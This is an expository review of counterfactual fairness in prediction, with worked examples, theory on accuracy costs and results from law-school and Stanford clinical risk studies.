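# Counterfactual fairness in clinical risk prediction and image classification: methods, results and accuracy costs

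## What counterfactual fairness requires of a prediction

A statistical model is counterfactually fair if every person would get the same prediction in a world where only that person's race, sex or other sensitive attribute, and whatever the attribute causes, had been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed this criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), with fields such as insurance, lending, hiring and policing in mind. Researchers have since applied it to clinical risk models, which use a patient's record to estimate the probability of death, illness or a long hospital stay, and to software that classifies photographs and X-rays.

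A simpler remedy for unfair predictions is to delete the sensitive attribute, A, from the model's inputs, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. This often fails because other inputs carry the same information. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive driving, which the insurer cannot observe, makes people more likely to own red cars and to have accidents. Members of one racial group also tend to own red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge that group, even if it never looks at race. The insurer cannot detect this mistake from correlations alone, because it needs some knowledge of why people own red cars.

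### Computing a counterfactual

A structural causal model expresses such knowledge as equations. It has unobserved (latent) variables U, observed variables, and an equation for each observed variable that determines its value from its direct causes. In the corresponding graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The descendants of A are the variables reachable from A by following the arrows, and all others are non-descendants. In *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, Carey and Wu (2022) draw a medical example in which age affects disease severity and severity affects survival, so severity and survival are both descendants of age.

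To intervene on a variable is to delete its equation and put a chosen value in its place. An intervention describes what would happen across a population. A counterfactual concerns one person whose record already exists, and computing it takes three steps, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer U from the person's record.
2. Set A to another value.
3. Keep U as it was and recompute everything that A causes.

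Suppose a lab score X equals U + 2A, where A is 0 or 1 and U is the patient's underlying health. A patient with A = 1 and X = 7 must have U = 5. Setting A to 0 while keeping U at 5 lowers the score to 5. A model that predicts risk as X/10 gives 0.7 for the real patient and 0.5 for the counterfactual one, so it violates counterfactual fairness. A model that predicts risk as U/10 gives 0.5 for both, so it satisfies the criterion.

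An attribute flip skips the third step. It changes the recorded A to 0 and leaves X at 7. The model that uses only X returns 0.7 before and after the flip, so it passes, even though A changes its prediction by 0.2. The flipped record describes a different patient, with A = 0 and U = 7. The flip can also make a fair model look unfair. A model that computes (X − 2A)/10 is counterfactually fair because its output equals U/10, yet the flip moves that output from 0.5 to 0.7.

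The last model shows that a fair predictor may need A as an input. Kusner and colleagues proved a general version for the insurance example. If the equations are linear and race has no effect on accidents, a regression on car colour alone violates the criterion, but adding race as an input satisfies it because the coefficient on race cancels the effect of race on colour. Medical writing does not always distinguish an attribute flip from a counterfactual. *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) calls a predictor fair if its output stays the same when each patient's attribute "is flipped to its counterfactual value", which a reader could easily take to mean an attribute flip.

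All of this depends on the equation for X. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that two causal models can share a graph and agree about every intervention but still give different counterfactuals. In the lab score example, suppose each patient has two unrelated background terms, one that sets the score when A = 0 and another that sets it when A = 1. If both terms followed the same distribution as U, no dataset or experiment would distinguish this model from X = U + 2A, but a score of 7 under A = 1 would reveal nothing about the same patient's score under A = 0. Kusner and colleagues concede that such equations are in general unfalsifiable. This concession and doubts about whether anyone can meaningfully intervene on race or sex underlie a long dispute over testing the criterion.

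### The definition

Let x be a person's recorded features and a the person's actual value of A. Write Ŷ(a′) for the prediction that results from the three steps when A takes the value a′. In this slightly simplified notation, a predictor is counterfactually fair if

P( Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a )

for every prediction y and every value a′ that A can take. Both sides condition on the same x and a, because both describe the same person. The left side gives the prediction in the actual world and the right side gives it in the world where A had been a′. Probabilities come in because a record seldom pins U down to a single value. Where it does, as with the lab score, and the predictor itself adds no randomness, the condition reduces to the equality of two numbers.

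The definition protects individuals. A looser rule, requiring only that A have no effect on predictions on average, would let a model lower its predictions for half of the population and raise them by the same amount for the other half. The definition does not require accuracy, so a model that gives every patient a risk of 0.3 satisfies it. If A affects the outcome Y itself, say because lenders' prejudice pushes some borrowers into default, then a predictor that always equals Y violates the definition because it changes when A changes. A hospital may want its model to use some effects of A, and for those cases the 2017 paper sketches a path-specific version that forbids only the effects along unfair causal paths.

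### Three ways to build a fair predictor

Kusner and colleagues show in a lemma that any predictor that uses only non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair, because changing A cannot change them. These non-descendants include latent variables that A does not cause. Kusner and colleagues use the lemma to set out three constructions, which they call levels, each with stronger assumptions than the one before.

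Level 1 uses only the observed non-descendants of A, so the modeller has to know which variables A affects but needs no equations. Some later authors have equated Level 1 with unawareness. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, rejects this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) and calls the two approaches diametrically opposite, because unawareness removes only A, whereas Level 1 also removes everything downstream of it.

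At Level 2, the modeler assumes that latent variables U, together with A, cause the observed features. The training algorithm draws many plausible values of U for each record, fits a predictor to those values, and averages the predictor's outputs for each new person. The features affect the prediction only through the information they provide about U.

Level 3 assumes that each feature is a function of its causes plus an error term, and it uses the error terms as inputs. In the linear case, Szepannek and Lübke (2021), in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, regress X on A, keep the residuals, and predict Y from them. If U and A are independent, the regression for the lab score would have a slope of 2, and the residual would equal U up to a constant.

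*Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) proves that restricting a model to non-descendants of A is sufficient but not necessary for counterfactual fairness, and presents a method that uses every available feature. The predictor (X − 2A)/10, for example, is fair even though it uses both A and X, a descendant of A.

### The law-school experiment

The 2017 paper also contains the first measurement of how much meeting the criterion reduces accuracy. Kusner and colleagues predicted law students' average first-year grades, using a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools that also recorded race, sex, college grades and scores on the law-school entrance exam (the LSAT). They judged that race and sex affect both college grades and LSAT scores, so Level 1 had no inputs. For Level 2 they postulated a latent variable, "knowledge", that influences both scores and the first-year grade.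 For Level 3 they regressed college grades and LSAT scores on race and sex and kept the residuals. They trained on 80% of the students and measured the root mean squared error, a typical size of the prediction error, on the other 20%.

| Model | Inputs | Error | Increase over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | Race, sex, college grades, LSAT | 0.873 | – |
| Unaware | College grades, LSAT | 0.894 | 2.4% |
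| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 | 6.4% |
| Level 3 | Residuals | 0.918 | 5.2% |

The fair models' error is therefore 5 to 6% higher. Part of the increase arises because the team scored the models against first-year grades, which carry the effects of race and sex that the fair models leave out. A separate theory addresses when counterfactual fairness must lower accuracy.

To check fairness, the team assumed the Level 2 model was true, used it to generate actual and counterfactual students, and compared their predicted grades. The baseline model's predictions shifted when race changed, and the unaware model's shifted somewhat less. Predictions hardly changed when only sex changed, because the fitted links from sex to the two scores were almost the same for men and women. This check could not have exposed a mistake in the causal model, because that same model generated the counterfactual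 students. The paper defends the practice as standard in causal machine learning, where researchers test a method on data that satisfy its assumptions.

Later groups have repeated the experiment and found similar losses of accuracy. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested four types of model and found that the Level 2 construction raised the error of each by about 6%. The type of model affected the error more than the fairness requirement did. A fair random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an error of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for a linear regression that used every input.

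In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) compared Black and white students and measured an accuracy loss of 8.6% for the original Level 2 predictor. Their own method corrects a finished model's outputs. It ranks a student among members of the same group with the same inferred ability, then assigns the grade that students at that rank receive on average across groups. This method had an accuracy loss of 5.4% and removed about 99% of the unfairness, measured by comparing the groups' predictions at equal ability. When the team inferred ability with a neural network instead, the accuracy loss of both methods fell below 0.5%, but 40% of the unfairness remained under the original predictor and 20% under the new one. A small accuracy loss can therefore mean that the method left much of the unfairness in place.

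Researchers can also revise the causal graph. *FairPFN* (2025) uses the same survey but adds two arrows to the graph, from college grades to the LSAT and from the LSAT to first-year grades. Both arrows are plausible given the order of events, and both change the attributes a counterfactual student would have.

### Why medical records leave Level 1 with almost nothing

In other school data, Level 1 kept some inputs but lost the best ones. Kim and Kim predicted final grades in mathematics and Portuguese at two Portuguese secondary schools, with gender as A. In the causal graph that an algorithm estimated from the data, gender affected study time, which affected grades from earlier in the year, so Level 1 had to drop those grades. The error of a linear regression rose from 2.03 to 4.17 in mathematics and from 1.20 to 2.82 in Portuguese. The samples were small (395 and 649 students), and a different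 graph might have let Level 1 keep some of the dropped inputs.

Medical records are a harder case. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) worked with diagnoses, procedures, drug orders, lab results and clinical notes. Their causal graph places all of these downstream of A, so removing the descendants of A leaves no inputs. This assumption is cautious but reasonable, because race, sex and age can affect who falls ill, who reaches a doctor and how the doctor treats them. Even a purely physiological lab value enters the record only if someone ordered the test.

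Social variables are little easier to use. *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction* estimates a causal graph with arrows from age to employment, education, marital status, housing stability and smoking. If A is age, a Level 1 model could not use any of these five variables. Clinical studies have mostly had to infer U or relax the criterion, and both options require further assumptions.

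### Group criteria and measures of accuracy

Most research on fair prediction uses group fairness criteria, which need no causal model. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. An alarm that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would have to go off for the same share of Black and white patients. Pfohl and colleagues consider demographic parity a poor fit for clinical risk, because it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the illness is more common in one group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires equal true and false positive rates across groups. The alarm must catch the same share of patients who develop sepsis in each group, and it must go off wrongly for the same share of those who do not. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, even when the illness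 is more common in one group.

In the lab example, if U is independent of A, a model that uses U satisfies both demographic parity and counterfactual fairness. But Silva shows that a model can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. For example, a model might report how many standard deviations a patient's score lies above or below the average of the patient's own group. If scores are normally distributed, its predictions have the same distribution in every group, so it satisfies demographic parity. However, a patient who ranks high under A = 1 might have ranked in the middle under A = 0, and no data can rule this out because nobody observes both scores for one person. Kim and Kim report that the Level 2 construction cut the distance between groups' predicted law-school grades from 1.03 to 0.13, which is good evidence about demographic parity but only indirect evidence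 about counterfactual fairness for any individual student.

Clinical studies report accuracy with three main measures:

- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, as *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* defines it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.
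- **The area under the precision-recall curve** summarises, over all alarm thresholds, the trade-off between the share of alarms that are correct and the share of true cases that the model catches. According to *A general mixture loss function to optimize a personalized predictive model*, it suits rare outcomes better than AUROC does, but the score of an uninformative model depends on how common the outcome is, so values from different hospitals or diseases are hard to compare.
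- **The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, with 0 as the ideal, as in *External validation and comparison of clinical prediction models*. If 10% of patients have the outcome, a model that gives everyone a risk of 0.1 already scores 0.09, so a low value for a rare outcome proves little without a baseline model beside it.

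## When the requirement lowers accuracy and when it does not

The law-school losses came from particular methods, so they do not show the minimum accuracy loss that counterfactual fairness requires. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) derived this minimum in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*. They assume that A takes two values, that the latent variable U is independent of A, and that a person's features X and value of A together determine U exactly. The lab score X = U + 2A fits these assumptions. Under these assumptions, each person has exactly one counterfactual record, and a model is fair if it gives the same prediction for the person's actual and counterfactual records.

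### The most accurate fair predictor

Take the most accurate model available, fair or not, and call it f. Apply it to the person's real record (x, a) and to the counterfactual record (x′, a′), then average the two results, weighting each by how common that value of A is:

fair prediction = P(A = a) · f(x, a) + P(A = a′) · f(x′, a′)

The rule gives the person and the counterfactual person the same average, so it is fair. Zhou and colleagues prove that no other fair predictor has a lower expected squared error or a lower expected cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicted probabilities.

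Suppose the outcome is the lab score X plus random noise, and half of the patients have A = 1. The most accurate model predicts X. For the patient with A = 1 and X = 7, this model predicts 7 on the real record and 5 on the counterfactual one, so the fair prediction is 6. In general, the fair predictor is U + 1. It is 1 too low for every patient with A = 1 and 1 too high for everyone else, which adds 1 to the mean squared error.

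Zhou and colleagues give a formula for this excess risk. Write μ₁(U) and μ₀(U) for the average outcome among people with a given U when A is 1 or 0. Then

excess risk = Var(A) × E[ (μ₁(U) − μ₀(U))² ]

In the example, Var(A) is 0.25 and the two averages always differ by 2, so the excess is 0.25 × 4 = 1. If only 10% of patients had A = 1, Var(A) would be 0.09 and the excess would fall to 0.36. However, the fair predictor would then be U + 0.2, which is off by 0.2 for the majority and by 1.8 for the minority, so the average loss can be small even when the loss in the smaller group is large.

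For cross-entropy, the excess equals the information that A provides about the outcome once U is known. Suppose that, among patients with the same U, half have A = 1 and a 30% risk of death, and half have A = 0 and a 10% risk. The fair prediction for all of them is 20%, which raises the Brier score from 0.15 to 0.16. The theorem does not cover AUROC.

The excess is zero when A adds no information about the outcome once U is known. Race does not affect accidents among equally aggressive drivers, so the car insurer can satisfy the criterion without losing accuracy.

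Because U is independent of A, the fair prediction also equals the average outcome among all people with the same U. A Level 2 model with the true U and unlimited data would make the same predictions. In simulations that gave every method the true U and counterfactuals, Zhou and colleagues still found the lowest error for their rule, so its advantage there must have come from learning better from limited data. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025), which extends the criterion from single predictions to sets of predictions, already lists the averaging rule among existing methods.

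### Mistakes in the causal model

Real studies have to estimate counterfactuals. Let ε be the largest distance between an estimated counterfactual record and the true one, and let L be the most that f can change when X changes by one unit. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average gap between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions is then at most Lε. The squared error exceeds that of the best fair predictor by at most

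Var(A) × ( L²ε² + 2Lε · E|μ₁(U) − μ₀(U)| )

Suppose A adds 2 to the lab score, but an analyst believes it adds 2.5. Then L is 1 and ε is 0.5. The patient with A = 1 and X = 7 gets 5.75, the average of 7 and 4.5. The true counterfactual patient, with A = 0 and X = 5, gets 6.25, the average of 5 and 7.5. The gap is 0.5, and the added error is 1.56 instead of 1, so this example reaches both bounds.

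If the analyst believes that A adds only 1.5, the gap is again 0.5, but the added error falls to 0.56. The model is more accurate than the best fair predictor because it is not fair. A surprisingly small loss of accuracy can be a sign that the causal model understates the effect of A. As with the law-school check, a test on counterfactuals from the same wrong equation would not reveal either mistake.

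Estimated counterfactuals may also look unlike any real record, and a model trained only on real records can be unreliable on them. Zhou and colleagues therefore also train on the estimated counterfactual records, giving each one the outcome of the real person. They tested this on artificial students from a generative model of the law-school survey, with sex as A, and hid the true counterfactuals from every method. The averaging rule with this extra training was fairer and more accurate than the Level 2 construction. In separate simulations, the averaging rule without this extra training was robust to random errors in the counterfactuals, but a constant bias in them made it less fair than Level 2.

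### Noisy records and partial fairness

Two patients with the same U and A can have different records, because chance also affects X. Generali Lince and colleagues allow for this by redrawing the chance part of X for the counterfactual person. A predictor is then fair if, among people with the same U, its predictions have the same distribution in every group. The best fair predictor can use some information in X that a predictor based on U alone ignores.

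A simulation illustrates the difference. The outcome almost equals X, and A reverses the effect of the latent variable on X. The baseline model is nearly perfect. A predictor based only on the latent variable has 111 times the baseline error, and the paper's ranking method has 101 times. This case is extreme, but it shows that the minimum loss can be very large when A strongly affects a predictable outcome.

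A modeller can also accept some unfairness. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that if a share α of the baseline model's unfairness may remain, the lowest possible excess risk is (1 − √α)² times the excess risk of full fairness. They measure unfairness in squared units. In the lab example, mixing X and U + 1 equally halves the gap between a patient's two predictions, from 2 to 1, which leaves a quarter of the unfairness. This adds 0.25 to the error, a quarter of what full fairness adds. Equal reductions in unfairness add more error as the model approaches full fairness.

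Many methods instead penalise the model during training when its prediction changes between the real and counterfactual records. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) points out that a model under a very heavy penalty can learn to give everyone the same prediction. In the lab example, this would add the variance of U plus 1 to the squared error, whereas the best fair predictor adds only 1. A large loss of accuracy under a heavy penalty may therefore come from the training method rather than the fairness criterion. The paper recommends comparing the unfairness of methods at equal accuracy.

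### When the recorded outcome is biased

So far the outcome in the data has been the one that matters. Now suppose that A has no effect on health, and that a recording bias adds 2 to both the score and the recorded outcome of patients with A = 1. The true outcome is U plus noise. The data look exactly as before, but the ranking of the predictors changes:

| Predictor | Added squared error, recorded outcome | Added squared error, true outcome |
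|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 |
| U + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| U | 2 | 0 |

Against the true outcome, X is off by 2 for half of the patients, while U + 1 is off by 1 for everyone. The fair predictor, U + 1, is now more accurate than X but still less accurate than U. On the recorded outcomes, however, U looks like the worst of the three, so a modeller who has only those outcomes would have no reason to choose it. Both stories produce the same data, so the modeller needs outside knowledge of how the hospital records outcomes to tell which column applies.

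Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask when the best fair predictor in biased data is also the most accurate of all predictors in an unbiased population. They assume that nothing in the causal model causes A, and that the association between A and the outcome is "purely spurious". This means that, once A is known, only the part of X that A does not affect carries information about the outcome. Under these assumptions they prove that the fair predictor is the most accurate in either of two situations:

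- **Selection on the outcome.** A and the outcome both affect who enters the dataset, and the outcome is as common in the dataset as in the unbiased population.
- **Selection on the predictors.** A and the features that cause the outcome affect who enters the dataset.

Their example of selection on the outcome is a dataset of patients who had lab work, which sick people and wealthier people are more likely to get. Suppose that 100 of 500 wealthy patients and 100 of 500 poor patients have a disease. All the wealthy patients get tested, but only 300 of the poor patients do: the 100 who are sick and half of the 400 who are healthy. The disease rate among tested patients is 20% for the wealthy and 33% for the poor, so a baseline model would wrongly learn that poverty raises the risk. A fair model would avoid that mistake. But the overall rate among tested patients is 25%, compared with 20% in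 the population, so the theorem would not guarantee that the fair model is the most accurate.

The theorem does not cover recording bias either. Anthis and Veitch explain that the result then depends on how the true outcome turns into the recorded one, and the lab example shows why, since U + 1 beats X but not U. Their experiment has the same pattern. They added an artificial attribute A to a census dataset on income, created three biased versions of the data, and measured the share of correct predictions in the biased and unbiased data:

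| Bias in the training data | Baseline, biased data | Fair, biased data | Baseline, unbiased data | Fair, unbiased data | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording bias | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on the outcome | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on the predictors | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

With recording bias, the fair model scores almost six points worse on the biased data but nearly two points better on the unbiased data, though still well below a model trained on unbiased data. With selection on the outcome, the fair model matches the one trained on unbiased data, as the theory predicts.

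Anthis and Veitch built their fair model by averaging the baseline predictions for A = 0 and A = 1 while leaving X unchanged. This attribute flip works only because they assume a purely spurious association. In the first lab example, where A affects the outcome through X, the same procedure would return X and leave the full gap of 2.

The choice of target can also be a value judgement. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) treats people as equal if they would be equal in an ideal world defined by social and legal requirements. A hospital predicting next month's deaths may have good reason to target outcomes in the actual world instead.

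### When group criteria give the same answer

Anthis and Veitch also show which causal graphs make counterfactual fairness equivalent to a group criterion such as demographic parity, equalized odds or calibration. Calibration requires that, among people with a positive prediction, the same share in each group actually has the outcome.

A path is a chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. It is open if it can carry a correlation. A path through a common effect is normally closed, but it opens when researchers select the data based on that effect, as in the lab-testing example. The unaffected features are the part of the record that A does not affect, and a fair predictor in this setting uses only those.

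| Equivalent criterion | Condition on the graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | No open path connects A to the unaffected features | Race affects which crimes police report, but not who commits them |
| Equalized odds | Every open path between A and the unaffected features passes through the outcome | Wealth and disease both affect who has lab work |
| Calibration | Every open path between A and the outcome passes through the unaffected features | A and financial history both affect who borrows from a bank |

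In the lab-work example, A and the unaffected features are correlated only through disease. The fair model's predictions are therefore unrelated to A among patients with the disease and among those without it, as equalized odds requires. In all three datasets of the census experiment, the fair models had a gap of 0.004 or less on the matching criterion and gaps of 0.08 to 0.82 on the other two.

A team that trusts its causal graph could test for counterfactual fairness with ordinary group statistics, but only if no causal effects exactly cancel each other. Silva's example, a model that scores patients relative to their group's average, violates this condition because it uses the protected attribute A to cancel the difference between groups. Researchers dispute the broader claim that counterfactual fairness always amounts to demographic parity. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy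 Group Fairness?* (2026) reports a face benchmark in which counterfactual fairness does not guarantee group fairness.

### Dividing the loss among causal paths

A hospital that forbids only some effects of A needs to know how much each restriction lowers accuracy. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) separates three routes between A and the outcome: a direct effect, an indirect effect through variables that A influences, and a spurious association through background variables that A does not cause. The path-specific excess loss is the increase in a model's loss when the modeller forbids one more route. Routes that remain allowed must have the same effect on the prediction as on the outcome.

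To see how this works, let A also raise the outcome directly by 1, so that the outcome is X + A plus noise, with X = U + 2A as before. Let U have a variance of 1, and consider only linear formulas in X and A. The best unrestricted predictor is X + A. Without the direct effect it becomes X + 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the squared error. Forbidding the indirect effect as well rules out X, so only a constant remains, and the total rises to 3.25. Reversing the order changes how the total divides:

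| Order | Loss from direct effect | Loss from indirect effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect first | 0.25 | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| Indirect effect first | 1.25 | 2.00 | 3.25 |
| Average | 0.75 | 2.50 | 3.25 |

Plečko and Bareinboim average over all possible orders (six for three routes). They prove that this gives the Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory for dividing a joint cost.

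Fairness along every path differs from counterfactual fairness. The best counterfactually fair predictor here is U + 1.5, which adds only 2.25 to the error. It equals X − 2A + 1.5, so A has an indirect effect of 2 and a direct effect of −2 on the prediction, which cancel. The path-by-path rule forbids this cancellation, so a predictor that follows it loses the information about U. But the rule restricts only average effects across the population, so in general it does not protect each individual.

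Plečko and Bareinboim applied the method to three datasets. They trained neural networks with a penalty for forbidden effects and searched for the smallest penalty at which a statistical test on separate data no longer detected a violation. The table gives the accuracy lost by removing each route, measured as the increase in root mean squared error for log salary and the reduction in AUROC for the other two outcomes.

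| Outcome | A | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log salary, US census data | Sex | 0.01 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Reoffending within two years, Florida | Race | negligible | about 12% | 6% |
| Default on a credit payment | Sex | not significant | 5% | not significant |

Removing the indirect effect lowers accuracy the most in every case, because that effect runs through informative variables such as education, prior offences and financial history. For salaries, removing the direct effect lowers accuracy the least and narrows the gap between men and women the most. Clinical models may have a similar problem, since diagnoses and lab results are their best predictors and are also likely descendants of A.

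Plečko and Bareinboim conclude from these results that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. They note that studies reporting no trade-off often use equalized odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies. Their conclusion is compatible with Anthis and Veitch's theorem because they measure losses against the outcomes in the data, while the theorem concerns accuracy in an unbiased population.

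Training a separate network for each combination of routes is laborious. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) derives exact formulas for the best predictor under such restrictions, for both squared error and cross-entropy, and uses them to calculate how much each restriction increases the loss. These calculations do not determine which routes are unfair. In Plečko and Bareinboim's credit example, a hypothetical bank keeps the indirect effect because it considers customers' spending behaviour a legitimate basis for predicting default.

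## Predicting long hospital stays and deaths with simulated counterfactual patients

The theory assumes that a patient's counterfactual record is available. Hospitals have no equations for producing one, so Pfohl and colleagues trained a neural network to simulate counterfactual patients from ordinary health records. Their 2019 study introduced counterfactual fairness to clinical risk prediction. Their fair models predicted long hospital stays almost as accurately as the baseline model, but were clearly worse at predicting deaths. Because of the study's design, we can't tell how much of that loss in accuracy comes from making the models fair.

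### Patients, records and outcomes

The team used clinical records from Stanford Medicine. They selected adults admitted since January 2010 who stayed more than 24 hours and picked one admission at random for anyone with several, which left 129,633 patients. Each model made its prediction as of 11:59 pm on the day of admission, using only earlier entries.

Each patient's record consisted of 368,117 binary features. Apart from some demographic items, each feature indicated whether a particular diagnosis, procedure order, prescription, lab test order or type of visit had ever appeared in the patient's history. The experiments did not use lab results or clinical notes, although the paper includes both in its general description of health records.

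The two outcomes were a hospital stay of seven days or more, which 20.1% of patients had, and death before discharge, which 2.3% had. The team ran six experiments, using race or ethnicity, gender, and age in four bands in turn as A for each outcome. They trained models on 80% of the patients, chose between them on 10% and tested on the remaining 10%.

Long stays were more common among Black patients (23.9%) than among white patients (20.4%), although the two groups had nearly equal death rates. The death rate rose with age, from 0.7% among patients under 45 to 3.6% among those aged 65 to 88. The highest death rate, 7.2%, was among the 3,593 patients whose race the hospital had not recorded. The team treated "unknown" as one of six values of race.

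### Why the team relaxed the criterion

Pfohl and colleagues start from the idea that a model should benefit a patient equally whatever group the patient belongs to. They assume that both kinds of error do harm, because a missed risk leaves an illness untreated and a false alarm leads to needless treatment. Under that assumption, a perfect predictor is best for every patient, but counterfactual fairness can rule it out.

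Suppose a patient stayed in hospital for nine days but would have stayed four if her race had been different. A perfect model predicts a long stay in the actual world and a short one in the counterfactual world. Counterfactual fairness requires the same prediction in both, so a fair model must be wrong in one of them. The team therefore proposed individual equalized counterfactual odds, which requires equal predictions only where the outcome is the same. If her counterfactual stay were eight days, both stays would count as long and the predictions would have to match.

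Write Y(a) for the patient's actual outcome and Y(a′) for the outcome had A been a′. The criterion is

P( Ŷ(a) | X = x, Y(a) = y, A = a ) = P( Ŷ(a′) | X = x, Y(a′) = y, A = a )

for every record x, outcome y and pair of values a and a′. It is equalized odds applied to one patient and that patient's counterfactuals, and a perfect predictor always satisfies it.

Under the relaxed criterion, if a patient stayed five days longer because her race led staff to treat her more slowly, the model may predict the delay. That is useful for planning beds, but much less acceptable if the prediction decides who receives extra care. The team acknowledge that past discrimination can distort recorded outcomes and that their argument depends on how a hospital uses the prediction. If every patient would prefer a positive prediction whatever the outcome, the original criterion, not the relaxed one, gives equal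 benefit. The team suggest that calibration across groups may matter more if clinicians can respond to only a few alarms.

### The assumed graph

In the causal graph, A and the latent variables U each affect both the record X and the outcome Y. There is no arrow between U and A or from X to Y.

Pfohl and colleagues adapted this graph from *Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018), where it also includes a treatment that A influences. Madras and colleagues point out that many sensitive attributes are fixed at conception, so everything in a record comes later. They use the record mainly as evidence about U.

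The missing arrows represent strong assumptions. Without an arrow from X to Y, an earlier operation can be a sign of poor health but cannot itself lengthen a later stay. The record also contains the demographic variables other than A, so when A is race, the graph treats a patient's age and sex as effects of race.

Because nothing causes A and U is independent of it, every difference between groups also counts as an effect of A under this graph, including the whole gap of 3.5 percentage points in long stays between Black and white patients. Under the same assumptions, leaving a patient's race unrecorded would more than triple the risk of death. A more likely explanation for the higher risk is that staff fail to record the race of some patients who arrive gravely ill.

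### Simulating a counterfactual patient

A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks. An encoder compresses each record into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder rebuilds the record from that code. Louizos, Shalit and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models*, adapted this tool to causal questions by treating the code as an estimate of hidden common causes. They called the result a causal effect variational autoencoder. The Stanford version works as follows:

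1. The encoder takes a patient's record and value of A and returns a mean and a spread for each of 128 numbers. A random draw from these distributions gives the code u.
2. One decoder uses u and A to rebuild the record, and another uses u and A to predict the outcome.
3. Training reduces the errors of both decoders. It also penalises any difference between the distribution of u and a standard normal distribution, first across all patients and then within each group.
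4. To simulate a counterfactual patient, the team keep u, replace a with a′ and run the outcome decoder again. It returns a probability, and a random draw turns this into an outcome, y′.

The penalty within each group makes u roughly independent of A, as the graph requires. The penalties on u also replace a term in the standard training objective that can leave u with no information about the patient.

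The random draw in the last step weakens the comparison of outcomes. If a patient has a 30% risk of a long stay whatever the value of A, and she did stay long, her simulated counterpart will still have a short stay 70% of the time. The rule about matching outcomes therefore sorts patients partly by chance. When the outcome is death, nearly all matching pairs are survivors.

### The three-part training loss

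The team then trained a separate network, f, to make the fair predictions. Its loss for one patient is

J( f(u, a), y ) + λ₁ Σ J( f(u, a′), y′ ) + λ₂ Σ [y = y′] · ( logit f(u, a′) − logit f(u, a) )²

where J is cross-entropy, the sums run over the other values of A, and the bracket equals 1 if the outcomes match and 0 if they do not. The first part rewards accuracy on the real patient and the second rewards accuracy on the simulated ones. The third is the fairness penalty, known as counterfactual logit pairing. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so the penalty depends on relative differences in risk. Moving a prediction from 1% to 2% costs about 300 times as much as moving it from 50% to 51%.

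Garg, Perot and colleagues introduced logit pairing for counterfactual fairness in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018). They studied software that flags abusive comments, including a model that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and the same sentence with "straight" 2% likely. They swapped the identity words in each training comment and penalised the absolute difference between the two logits, which reduced such gaps without harming accuracy. They also warned that some pairs should not receive equal scores, because "gay" can serve as an insult where "straight" does not, so in one variant they applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments. The clinical version similarly exempts pairs with different outcomes.

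This exemption has less effect than it seems to. The network f does not receive the outcome as an input, and because the simulated outcome is random, any patient may end up in a matching pair. The penalty can reach zero only if f gives the same prediction for a and a′ at every value of u, which is the original counterfactual fairness criterion. Under a heavy penalty, f therefore has to predict from u alone, much like a Level 2 model. Pfohl and colleagues did not train a model on the original criterion, so their results cannot show whether relaxing it preserved any accuracy.

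### Accuracy and fairness in the test data

The baseline model was a neural network that used the full record and all the sensitive attributes. The table compares its AUROC with that of the fair models at five values of λ₂, the weight of the fairness penalty.

| Outcome | A | Baseline | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | Race | 0.851 | 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.843 |
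| Long stay | Gender | 0.851 | 0.840 | 0.841 | 0.842 | 0.839 | 0.835 |
| Long stay | Age | 0.851 | 0.822 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.835 |
| Death | Race | 0.893 | 0.859 | 0.856 | 0.820 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Death | Gender | 0.893 | 0.879 | 0.868 | 0.871 | 0.872 | 0.760 |
| Death | Age | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.829 | 0.823 | 0.822 | 0.810 |

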